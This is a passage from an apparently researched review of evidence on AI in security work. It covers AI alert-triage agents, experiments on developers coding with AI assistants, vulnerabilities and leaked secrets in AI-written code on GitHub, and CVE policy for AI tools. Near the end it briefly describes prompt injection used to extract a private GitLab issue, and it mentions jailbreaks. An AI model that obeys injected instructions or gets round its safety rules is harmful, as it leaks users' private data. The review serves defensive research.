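An analyst often works alongside the AI system and may correct it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts who investigated simulated alerts with and without an agent from Dropzone AI. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the trial randomly assigned 148 people with varied experience to the two groups and scored their work against expert answers.

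- **Speed:** analysts with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster.
- **Accuracy:** their investigations were 22% to 29% more accurate.

Dropzone AI supported the project, although the alliance's own researchers analysed the data and the company reportedly had no influence on the findings. Random assignment makes it likely that the agent caused the difference. But percentage gains don't show how many mistakes remained, and the scenarios may have suited the vendor's product.

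The trial is also weak evidence about missed attacks. It covered escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm a malicious finding (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype*, 2025). These analysts would never have seen an attack that the initial sorting had wrongly dismissed.

Advertised gains are less informative than either result. Microsoft promotes its security products by claiming that analysts can identify malicious emails "up to" 550% faster. This figure is a best case, and it doesn't measure how many emails the analysts judged correctly.

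### Results from live use

The 80% figure comes from an agent that Freitas and Gharib built for Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for security teams. The agent searches the records around an incident for malicious activity that other detectors missed. If it finds any, it raises a new alert; it doesn't sort existing ones. Microsoft has deployed it to tens of thousands of organisations.

Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and marked 871 (80.1%) as correct. Precision was lowest, at 73%, for alerts about the start of an attack, when there is little evidence and an unusual but innocent login can look suspicious. The ten organisations that graded the most alerts supplied only 23% of the grades, so a few customers did not determine the result. However, customers graded only some alerts, and those may differ from the rest. Their grades could also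 be wrong, and both researchers work for Microsoft.

The agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. The customers' grades don't cover the other 85%, where it may have correctly found nothing or missed an attack.

Freitas and Gharib estimated what the agent misses by taking ten complex incidents, hiding all the alerts from one phase of each attack, and checking whether the agent could rediscover the activity. The agent recovered 66% of the hidden activity when it used GPT-5.4, and 97% of its findings were correct. The live service had used GPT-4.1, which did worse on this test, so the 80% and the 66% describe different versions of the agent.

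Even GPT-5.4's 66% may be too optimistic, because other detectors had already caught all the hidden activity, so it must have left recognisable traces. Attacks that no detector noticed are probably harder to find. Precision will probably also be lower in live use, because every test incident contained something to find, as in the benchmarks of known software flaws.

### Missed attacks and other gaps

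The studies of live use and of analysts working with AI don't measure how many real attacks get past the system. A team could estimate this by having analysts recheck a random sample of the alerts the AI closed, but the sample would have to be very large. If one closed alert in 10,000 hid an attack, the team would need to recheck about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Staging mock attacks is cheaper, and shows whether the system catches the methods the testers thought to use. When a team discovers a real attack, it can also check whether the AI had closed an earlier alert about it. This would reveal some real attacks the AI missed, but not those that nobody ever discovers.

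This research also lacks tests of how models respond to an attack. Deason and colleagues hope to add one, but they point out that the right response depends on the business. Disconnecting an infected server may be sensible at one company but do more harm than the attack at another. Experts may also disagree about which attack to deal with first.

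## Experiments with developers who use AI assistants

In ordinary work, a programmer decides what to ask an AI assistant and then accepts, edits or rejects the answer, so the finished program may be more or less secure than the model's own output. In experiments with developers, researchers therefore examine the finished program, whereas tests of a model alone cover only the code it produces. Researchers can also ask developers how secure they think their code is and compare the answers with the flaws found in it.

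Experiments published since 2022 have not settled whether AI assistants make people's code less secure. They show more consistently that people overrate the security of their code, with or without an assistant.

### The early experiments

The first three experiments are mainly of historical interest because the assistants they used are now obsolete. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reported that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) concluded that an assistant introduced no new security risks. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) reported more secure code with an assistant, but only on the harder of two problems.

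| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47, mostly students | 58 students | 25, mostly students |
| Comparison | 33 with AI, 14 without | 29 with AI, 29 without | Each person solved one problem with AI and one without |
| Assistant | OpenAI's Codex, in a separate window | A smaller Codex model that completed code as people typed | GitHub Copilot |
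| Work | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven functions of a shopping-list program in C | A sign-in function and a transaction function in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours in total | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
| Main measure | Share of people with a secure answer | Flaws per line of code | Share of listed weaknesses avoided |

Perry's assisted group had a lower share of secure answers on four of the five tasks. For example, 21% wrote secure encryption code, compared with 43% of the people who worked alone. But the unassisted group had only 14 people, so each counts for seven percentage points. When the researchers combined the five tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

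Sandoval and colleagues concluded that assisted users produced serious flaws at a rate at most 10% higher than unassisted users. The 10% is the margin they had decided to tolerate, not a measured difference, and they tested whether the data ruled out a larger increase. The assisted group had fewer serious flaws per line, 22% fewer in functions that passed the basic tests. The test result was statistically significant across all functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance for those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

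The assisted students also finished more code. Their 204 compiling functions contained 451 serious flaws, or about 2.2 per function, while the other group's 139 contained 290, or about 2.1 per function. An assistant can therefore add flaws to a project while leaving the flaw rate almost unchanged, because people complete more code with it. The assisted students wrote 60% of their programs' code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws.

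The improvement Asare and colleagues saw is weak evidence that Copilot helps. On the harder problem, the median score was 54 out of 100 with Copilot and 42 without, a difference of one and a half weaknesses out of twelve. With so few participants, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). On the easier problem, the medians were identical.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the conflict. Several of Perry's tasks depended on a single decision, such as which encryption method or library to use, and a user who accepted a bad suggestion got the whole answer wrong. The other two experiments used C, where many flaws are memory-handling mistakes that people often make without help. Perry's assisted group did no worse on the C task either, with 21% of answers secure compared with 14% for the unassisted group. The studies also counted different things, and only Perry's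 percentages include people whose code did not work. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) points out that researchers still have no standard method for comparing code written by people, models and the two together.

### A larger experiment with Gemini

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 159 developers through the freelancing website Upwork and assigned 53 each to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. Everyone had to build part of a Python website where users register, log in, and add or delete links. The instructions asked them to pay attention to security.

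Two researchers checked the 138 working solutions for five types of flaw. These included cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend, and improper input validation, in which the program accepts data without checking it properly.

| Share of working solutions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
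| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average number of flaw types avoided, out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

Developers who used Gemini did better on password storage and SQL injection and hardly differed on the rest. Veracode found a similar pattern when it tested models alone, so an assistant seems to help developers most in avoiding the mistakes that models avoid on their own.

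The overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and neither was the difference between paid Gemini and no AI (p = 0.065 after correcting for multiple comparisons). This does not show that Gemini had no effect. The researchers chose a sample size to give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which on this scale is a gap of roughly 0.6 between the best and worst groups if the third group falls halfway between them. The gap they observed was smaller, at 0.45.

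A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of paid Gemini of about zero to 0.9 more flaw types avoided. For free Gemini, the interval runs from 0.2 fewer to 0.7 more. A large harm is therefore unlikely, at least on this task, while a useful benefit remains possible. However, only 41 people in the free Gemini group produced working code, compared with 47 without AI and 50 with paid Gemini, so the people left in the analysis may differ between groups in ways that affect security.

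### Professional developers with and without Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment on code whose purpose is security. The researchers hired 44 professional developers, who each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other, harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission but without the password. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and told all the developers that security would be assessed.

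Copilot helped people write working code. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it.

Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task. In the connection task, all 44 people left out the check that the server's certificate matches the name of the server they meant to reach. An attacker with a valid certificate for another server could therefore intercept the connection. 18 of 22 people with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it also used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a version. In the Gmail task, every solution the researchers assessed lacked the same three protections.

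These results are weak evidence of whether Copilot makes code less secure, because the developers who worked without it also failed most of the checks. A task that about half of unassisted developers complete securely would be a better test. The experiment does show that Copilot did not help developers make their code secure as much as it helped them make it work.

#### What the developers asked for

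Only two of the 44 developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts. Five others used security-related wording they had copied from the task description.

One of the two developers asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail code from a security perspective. Copilot recommended storing credentials more safely, but the developer did not make the change. The other developer told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted any certificate, and Copilot corrected this only after the developer asked it to double-check.

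The researchers reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing name checks. It did not address the three protections that every Gmail solution lacked. Asking for a review would therefore have removed some of the flaws but left serious ones in code that a developer might then consider checked.

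### Confidence compared with results

After each task, the developers in Mousavi's study said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and combine the two tasks.

| "I believe that I solved this task securely" | With Copilot (44 solutions) | Without Copilot (44 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 31 (70%) | 31 (70%) |
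| Neutral | 10 (23%) | 5 (11%) |
| Disagreed or strongly disagreed | 3 (7%) | 8 (18%) |

One simple measure of overconfidence is the share of people who believe their code is secure minus the share whose code is secure. Since no solution was fully secure, this difference was 70 percentage points both with and without Copilot. Fewer people recognised that their code was insecure when they had used Copilot, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect on these answers.

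The standard for "fully secure" was strict, and some developers may have meant only that their code was reasonably safe. But 14 of the 22 people who attempted the Gmail task without Copilot said they had solved it securely, and only 10 of the 22 had produced fully working code. At least four people were therefore wrong about whether their code fully worked, however they understood "secure".

Jost and colleagues also found high confidence in every group. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the security of their solutions at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, these ratings are about 71, 74 and 75, while the actual security scores are 36, 41 and 45. The ratings and scores don't measure exactly the same thing, so the size of the gap between them means little, but there is no sign that it was wider for people who used Gemini.

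Both results differ from those of Perry's experiment, where the assisted group was on average more confident about security on every task, despite doing worse on most of them. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it. Asare's assisted participants were also more confident on the harder problem, but their code was slightly more secure.

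The finding that an AI assistant makes people more confident while making their code worse therefore rests mainly on one small experiment with an old model. There is much better evidence for overconfidence itself, which programmers evidently also show when they work without AI.

In Perry's experiment, people who trusted the tool less tended to write safer code. On a task about restricting access to files, assisted participants with secure answers rated their trust in the AI at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. This doesn't prove that distrust made the code safer, because participants who already knew the secure answer had a good reason to distrust a tool that suggested something else.

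Jost and colleagues found a more general form of this caution. Gemini's users rated their trust in it to generate secure code at only 4.1 to 4.2 out of 7, well below the ratings they gave their own solutions. They also estimated that they had adopted more than half of its suggestions. Many presumably thought their own checking had fixed what Gemini got wrong.

### The effect of experience

Developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat more secure code in the Gemini experiment. Roughly five more years of experience was associated with 43% higher odds of avoiding a flaw according to one passage in Jost and colleagues' paper, but 23% higher odds according to their table of results. The correlation between experience and security was weak, at 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores.

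The researchers conclude that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience, but their experiment is poor evidence for this. They could not assign experience to participants, and experienced developers may differ in other ways. In their results, paid Gemini was also associated with a 54% increase in the odds, a larger increase than for five years of experience. The estimate for Gemini is less certain, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the result gives little reason to think that experience matters more.

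Security experience gave no clear advantage. People who reported some scored 1.95 on average, compared with 2.20 for those who reported none. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same. With paid Gemini, people without security experience averaged 2.68 and the others 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since these two subgroups had only 19 and 31 people, and a single course counted as experience.

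In Perry's study, by contrast, people who had taken a security class wrote more secure code across the five tasks (p = 0.049), and on most tasks they were less likely to copy the assistant's output. On the database task, people with security experience copied 7% of the outputs they received, and the others copied 25%. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, more experienced programmers were more likely to get the Gmail task working, but no participant, however experienced, wrote fully secure code.

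How people use the assistant's output may matter more than how long they have been programming. In Perry's experiment, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, also linked careful reading to fewer accepted bugs, though only a quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it.

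### Engineers working with a coding agent

The people in these experiments mostly used assistants that complete code or answer questions. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The engineers chose whether to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. None of the task descriptions mentioned security, although each task involved a security decision.

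No engineer mentioned security in the first prompt, even though interviewers had asked them about it just beforehand. Only two caught a security problem not mentioned in the task. One was building a page where users edit their profiles, and noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have changed another person's profile. After the first fix, the other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it identified a way to overload the server that the engineer had not considered.

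Bappy and colleagues argue that AI tools move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. The interviews support this as a description of how the engineers see their work. One said that security "considerations take a backseat" when using AI. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the engineers would have caught more problems if they had written the code themselves. One engineer also said that the result would not have been good enough for their actual job.

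The study found no link between performance and whether engineers had started their careers before or after AI tools became common. But there were only two successes, and no engineer had more than five years of experience, so the study could have detected only a very strong link.

#### How far the experiments apply to current work

Most of the tasks took a few hours or less, and the participants worked alone on small programs. In a company, colleagues and automated checks might catch some of the flaws, but others might be harder to find in a larger codebase. Most participants were students or freelancers, and the experiments excluded people who cannot program. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who build software by instructing AI, found that non-programmers more often leave all the coding to the AI.

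The instructions could also have affected the results. Jost, Mousavi and Asare all told participants that security mattered, and people may pay even less attention to it in ordinary work.

The biggest difference between these experiments and current practice is the tools. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. These agents produce more code than people can realistically review. Newer models also write safer code than the ones in these experiments, so the flaw rates above are probably too high for current tools. Nobody knows whether that improvement outweighs the loss of human checking. Research on users has been slow to catch up. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use AI coding tools and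 found that most covered ChatGPT or Copilot and none specifically analyzed work with agents.

No published experiment yet appears to have assigned developers to work with or without a current coding agent and then compared the security of their code. The closest studies either don't measure security or don't include developers.

- **Speed:** *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large projects. They estimated that Cursor, a coding agent, had made them 20% more productive, but they took 19% longer with it.
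- **Agents alone:** for *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two coding agents built 400 web applications, half of them with a list of security requirements in the prompt. No developers took part.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that "vibe-coded" changes, where the user leaves the coding to the agent, introduced suspected vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. When people and agents wrote the code together, the rate was much closer to that of people alone. This is consistent with the idea that human involvement helps, but people may also leave different kinds of work to an agent. The counts come from Semgrep, the static analyser whose warnings were right only about half the time in Firouzi and Ghafari's test.

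## Studies of AI-written code in public projects

Programmers publish much of their work on GitHub, a website that stores code and the history of its changes. Researchers can therefore study AI-written code that people chose to keep, as well as code generated for tests and experiments.

The amount of AI-written code is growing rapidly. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 22 public commits (saved sets of changes) that named the coding agent Claude Code as co-author in January 2025, and 2.16 million in December. Such commits made up 0.4% of all public commits that year. By about March 2026 the share had passed 4%, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. In one Anthropic project, a compiler, Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), which gives this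 example, says people are unlikely to thoroughly review all code that arrives at such a pace.

### How researchers identify AI-written code

Code rarely shows who wrote it, so researchers rely on several kinds of clue.

| Clue | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | A note that ChatGPT wrote a function | Code without such a note |
| Signature on a change | A co-author line naming Claude, or an agent's own account | Tools that leave no signature, and signatures that someone removed |
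| Complaint in a later change | "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" | Flaws that nobody noticed or blamed on AI |
| Style, as judged by a classifier | Typical naming and structure | AI-written code that resembles human code |
| Saved chat | A program that GPT wrote for a developer | Code from tools whose chats are private |

Each clue can also mislead. A signature shows that a tool contributed to a change, but a person may have written some of the lines. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, therefore does not treat a project's use of an agent as proof that the agent wrote a particular fix.

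*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched GitHub for commit messages that described fixing a mistake by any of 17 AI tools, which left 914 commits to inspect by hand. Such messages identify real problems but cannot give a failure rate, because nobody writes them about AI code that works.

Classifiers can find AI-written code that isn't labeled as such, but they also put some human code in the AI group. This misclassified code makes up the largest share of the group where AI wrote little of the code, and it makes any real difference in security look smaller than it is.

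*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from developers' conversations with GPT models and found 56 vulnerabilities, so at most 2.4% of the pieces were vulnerable. The conversations show exactly what the models wrote, but many of the pieces may never have become part of a program.

### Files that credit an AI tool

The largest study based on comments is *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025). It appeared in October 2025, but Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024, so the code is much older than current models. Their search for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot" returned 82,413 results. After removing duplicates, documents and other unsuitable files, they kept 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

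They then checked the files with CodeQL, a static analyser. It flagged at least one weakness in 861 files, or 11% to 12% depending on which files are counted. The table leaves out files that CodeQL could not read properly.

| Tool | Language | Files | Share with a flagged weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Python | 3,745 | 16.2% |
| ChatGPT | JavaScript | 2,009 | 8.7% |
| ChatGPT | TypeScript | 1,482 | 2.5% |
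| GitHub Copilot | Python | 173 | 18.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | JavaScript | 89 | 9.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | TypeScript | 28 | 7.1% |
| Tabnine | All three | 24 | 8.3% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | JavaScript and TypeScript | 30 | 0% |

The language made more difference than the tool. Copilot's higher rate in TypeScript comes from two files, and the samples for Tabnine and CodeWhisperer are too small to support any ranking.

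Schreiber and Tippe also ranked the tools by lines of code per weakness, and concluded that Copilot was safer for Python and TypeScript and ChatGPT for JavaScript. Their published totals give the opposite result in all three languages. In Python, Copilot's 38,697 lines had 238 weaknesses, or one per 163 lines, while ChatGPT's code had one per 229. The paper instead reports one per 1,739 lines for Copilot and one per 399 for ChatGPT. They may have averaged the flawed files separately, but whether or not they did, their advice to choose a tool by language has little support.

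The 12% figure could be too low or too high. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, CodeQL missed two-thirds of the vulnerable samples, and a third of its warnings were wrong. If its error rates were the same here, about 24% of the files would be vulnerable. The figure could also be too high because Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written. In half of the flawed files, the first weakness was at least 43 lines below the comment, where a person might have written the code.

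The closest earlier study, by Fu and colleagues, found weaknesses in about 30% of the code snippets that programmers had credited to Copilot. The lower figure in Schreiber and Tippe's newer study doesn't show that AI-written code improved, because the two studies used different samples and analysers. We also can't tell from either figure whether people would have done better. Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written files for comparison, and they suspect that students and beginners are especially likely to leave comments crediting AI tools.

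*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports a much higher figure for software that people had built by instructing AI. Of the applications that were online, 91.0% had at least one vulnerability, most often in access control, injection or authentication. This figure is a share of whole applications, so it depends heavily on their size. If each file had a 12% chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others, an application with 20 files would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. A fair comparison would need human-written applications of similar size.

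### Changes proposed by coding agents

Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Several studies from 2026 use AIDev, a collection of these pull requests in which agents are identified by their accounts, labels and commit signatures. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev's main subset, 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 fairly popular projects. OpenAI's Codex made 21,799 of them and Claude Code only 459, so averages across the subset mostly reflect Codex's work.

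Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000. Even these security-related pull requests introduced weaknesses, including injection, path traversal and slow regular expressions. Slow regular expressions also appeared in newer models' code on CWEval.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined "silent" pull requests, those nobody had discussed, and found that 98.53% did not change the number of vulnerabilities in the project. This is limited reassurance, because a change that fixes one flaw and adds another also has a net effect of zero, and many changes have nothing to do with security. Reviewers were no more likely to reject a pull request because of its effect on security, so on this evidence, a maintainer's acceptance is not a sign that an agent's change is safe.

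### Vulnerability records traced to AI-written code

Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker from researchers at Georgia Tech, starts with confirmed flaws and traces each one back to the code's author in four steps.

1. It collects published advisories and finds the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines.
3. It checks that commit for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools.
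4. A language model studies the fix and the earlier commit, and judges whether the earlier commit caused the flaw.

One flaw on the list was in MyTube, where code with Claude Code's signature let an outsider become an administrator without logging in. Another was in the encryption library wolfSSL, in code linked to the agent Devin.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* page lists 78 flaws from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them High or Critical. The page labels them CVEs, but at least one has only a GitHub advisory number. The breakdown below covers the 74 cases the project had found by 20 March and combines figures from Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

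| Period | Flaws traced to AI-written code |
|---|---|
| May to December 2025 | About 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| 1 to 20 March 2026 | 35 |

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 flaws in March. It had become very popular and it leaves one of the clearest signatures, so the count can't show that it writes worse code than its competitors.

About 20 of the 74 confirmed cases were in a single project, OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in January 2026. The rise therefore reflects the attention OpenClaw received as well as the spread of AI-written code. Because OpenClaw is an AI tool, these cases count both as flaws in AI-written code and as flaws in AI tools.

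#### Why the true number is probably higher

The project could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. It cannot examine closed software, and it misses AI-written code without a signature. OpenClaw, for example, had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but most of the signatures were gone. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register that the real total was probably five to ten times higher, which would be 370 to 740 flaws. This is a guess based on projects like OpenClaw, and other projects may have lost fewer signatures.

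Missed cases very probably outnumber false ones, so "lower bound" is a reasonable informal description of the project's numbers. The project calls them "a strict lower bound", but that would require every listed case to be correct. According to its code page, an initial screening by a language model is about 80% precise, and the project warns that the results may contain errors even after the more thorough investigation that follows.

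Dividing 74 by the 43,849 advisories scanned at the time gives 0.17%, far below Claude Code's 4% share of public commits. Zhao rightly rejects the conclusion that AI-written code is safer. The missing signatures are one reason for the gap. In addition, many recorded flaws are in code people wrote before coding agents existed, and most new commits are in small projects where nobody looks for vulnerabilities or requests a CVE number.

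### Leaked passwords and keys

Programmers sometimes leave a secret, such as a password or an access key, in code they publish. Anyone who finds it may be able to use the account it belongs to. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting these leaks, reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The 3.2% covers only Claude Code, though people often quote it as a figure for AI-assisted code in general.

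Claude Code commits are not closely comparable with other commits. From April, they had about twice as many lines on average, so twice as many leaks per commit means roughly the same rate per line. The people and projects probably differed too. More than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 were new that year, and someone who builds an AI application with Claude Code is likely to handle more access keys than someone who corrects a typo in an old project. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since a person decides what to publish.

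The gap had also closed by December. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13, the same as the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the drop followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Commit sizes evened out at about the same time, so a better model may not fully explain the drop.

The yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the figure for the peak month, so GitGuardian cannot have calculated the yearly and monthly figures in the same way. The evidence that Claude Code's rate was higher for part of 2025 is stronger than the evidence for the exact ratio.

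New leaked secrets on GitHub rose by 34% in 2025, to 28.65 million, the largest increase GitGuardian has recorded. Commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The total therefore grew because people published more code, and AI tools probably contributed to that increase in code. GitHub's automatic blocking of some leaks may have helped lower the rate per commit.

### What a fair comparison with human code would need

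A fair comparison between AI-written and human-written code would need human code from similar projects that does similar work. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a classifier to identify AI-written code in the 1,000 top GitHub projects and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine code that connects components, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. A simple average across all of this code would make AI look safer than it is, because a flaw in a test file is seldom useful to an attacker. Comparing beginners' AI-built applications with established human projects would make AI look less safe than it is.

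A fair study would also count flaws per line and per change. The rate per line shows how carefully the code was written, while the rate per change shows how often a reviewer will face a flaw. GitGuardian's figures show how much these rates can differ. Line counts can also mislead. The Register cites an estimate that Claude Code added 30.7 billion lines to public projects in 90 days. Even if all of its roughly 15 million commits had fallen in that period, they would average about 2,000 lines each, so the total probably includes a lot of data and automatically generated files.

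Finally, researchers would need to follow each change through review and for some time afterwards, because a flaw can do harm only if reviewers miss it, and it may then stay in use for years. The studies meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Study | Human code for comparison | What it measures | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | None | Flagged weaknesses per file and per line | Not followed |
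| Vibe Security Radar | None | Confirmed flaws, without a rate | Includes only flaws that someone found |
| GitGuardian | All public commits | Leaked secrets per commit | Not compared |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits in the same projects | Size of changes, reversals and bug fixes | Followed, but not for security |
| *AI Code in the Wild* | Human code in the same set of projects | Types of weakness | How long flaws last |
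| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement* | Matched human code | Structure and security | Later changes of any kind |

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) has the advantage of comparing AI and human commits within the same projects. Maintainers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reversed those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human ones. The agents evidently differ too much for a single verdict on AI-written code. Reversal rates are also a poor measure of security, because maintainers don't reverse commits for flaws they haven't noticed.

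*AI Code in the Wild* comes closer to measuring how long flaws remain in code. Some types of weakness were unusually common in the AI-written code, and nearly identical insecure code appeared in unrelated projects. When reviewers checked changes only superficially, flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that whether AI-written code was more or less secure than matched human code depended on the programming language. It also found that commits involving AI needed more changes later, though some of those changes may have been improvements unrelated to security. The study identified code only as "likely" AI-written.

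Even good matching has limits. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that studies of public projects don't compare each piece of AI-written code with a human version that does the same job. Such pairs are easy to create in a test but rare in real projects, because developers have little reason to build the same feature twice. Researchers could instead assign a project's pending tasks at random to people or AI agents, put all the code through the same review, and count the flaws that remain a year later.

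## How flaws in AI tools are recorded

Georgia Tech's tracker uses public vulnerability records to find flaws in AI-written code. The same records also cover flaws in AI tools, such as model servers, coding assistants and agent frameworks. Whether a flaw gets a record depends on what an attacker gains from it, where the software runs and which organisation decides. The standard labels usually describe the faulty code well, but they often don't show whether a language model was involved in the attack.

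### Which flaws qualify for a CVE record

The CVE Program treats all technologies equally, including cloud and AI, according to notes from one of its workshops (CVE Program, 2024). The issuer of a CVE record has to decide whether the flaw lets someone break a written or implied security policy, for example by gaining access they should not have.

The simplest case is an ordinary software bug in a model server, the program that runs a model and answers requests to it. Shifat and colleagues give the example of vLLM, an open-source server that rebuilt program objects from untrusted data. Issuers should also count an unsafe default setting as a vulnerability if it allows a direct attack, so a tool that requires no login by default can qualify even if its code works as intended.

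Prompt injection qualifies for a vulnerability record when it breaches security. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. A prompt injection that only made an assistant write a bad summary would normally not be recorded, because it would not breach security.

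Prompting a model into producing bad output usually doesn't qualify for a CVE record. OpenAI (2025), which issues CVE records for its own products, excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and asks people to report them elsewhere. The CVE Program's rules support this choice but don't quite settle it. Under these rules, issuers should not record a way past an inherently imperfect defence unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. A model's training to refuse harmful requests seems to be inherently imperfect, since no developer can guarantee that it will always work. But an issuer that cannot clearly decide whether to record a case should assign it a CVE number.

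Suppliers differ most in how they record flaws in hosted services, which run on the supplier's own computers and can be fixed for every customer at once. In *CVE-2026-42824*, a record of a command-injection flaw in its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft says it has already fixed the flaw and published the record for transparency. OpenAI generally does not reserve a CVE number for flaws on its servers. The same kind of flaw could therefore have a record in Copilot and none in ChatGPT, and comparing the two companies' totals would make the more open company look less secure.

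If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign it a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that supervises issuers must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the organisation must direct another issuer to assign a number. If a supplier quietly fixes a flaw in a hosted service and nobody publishes it, the supervising organisation never reviews it.

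#### Whether a model itself can have a vulnerability

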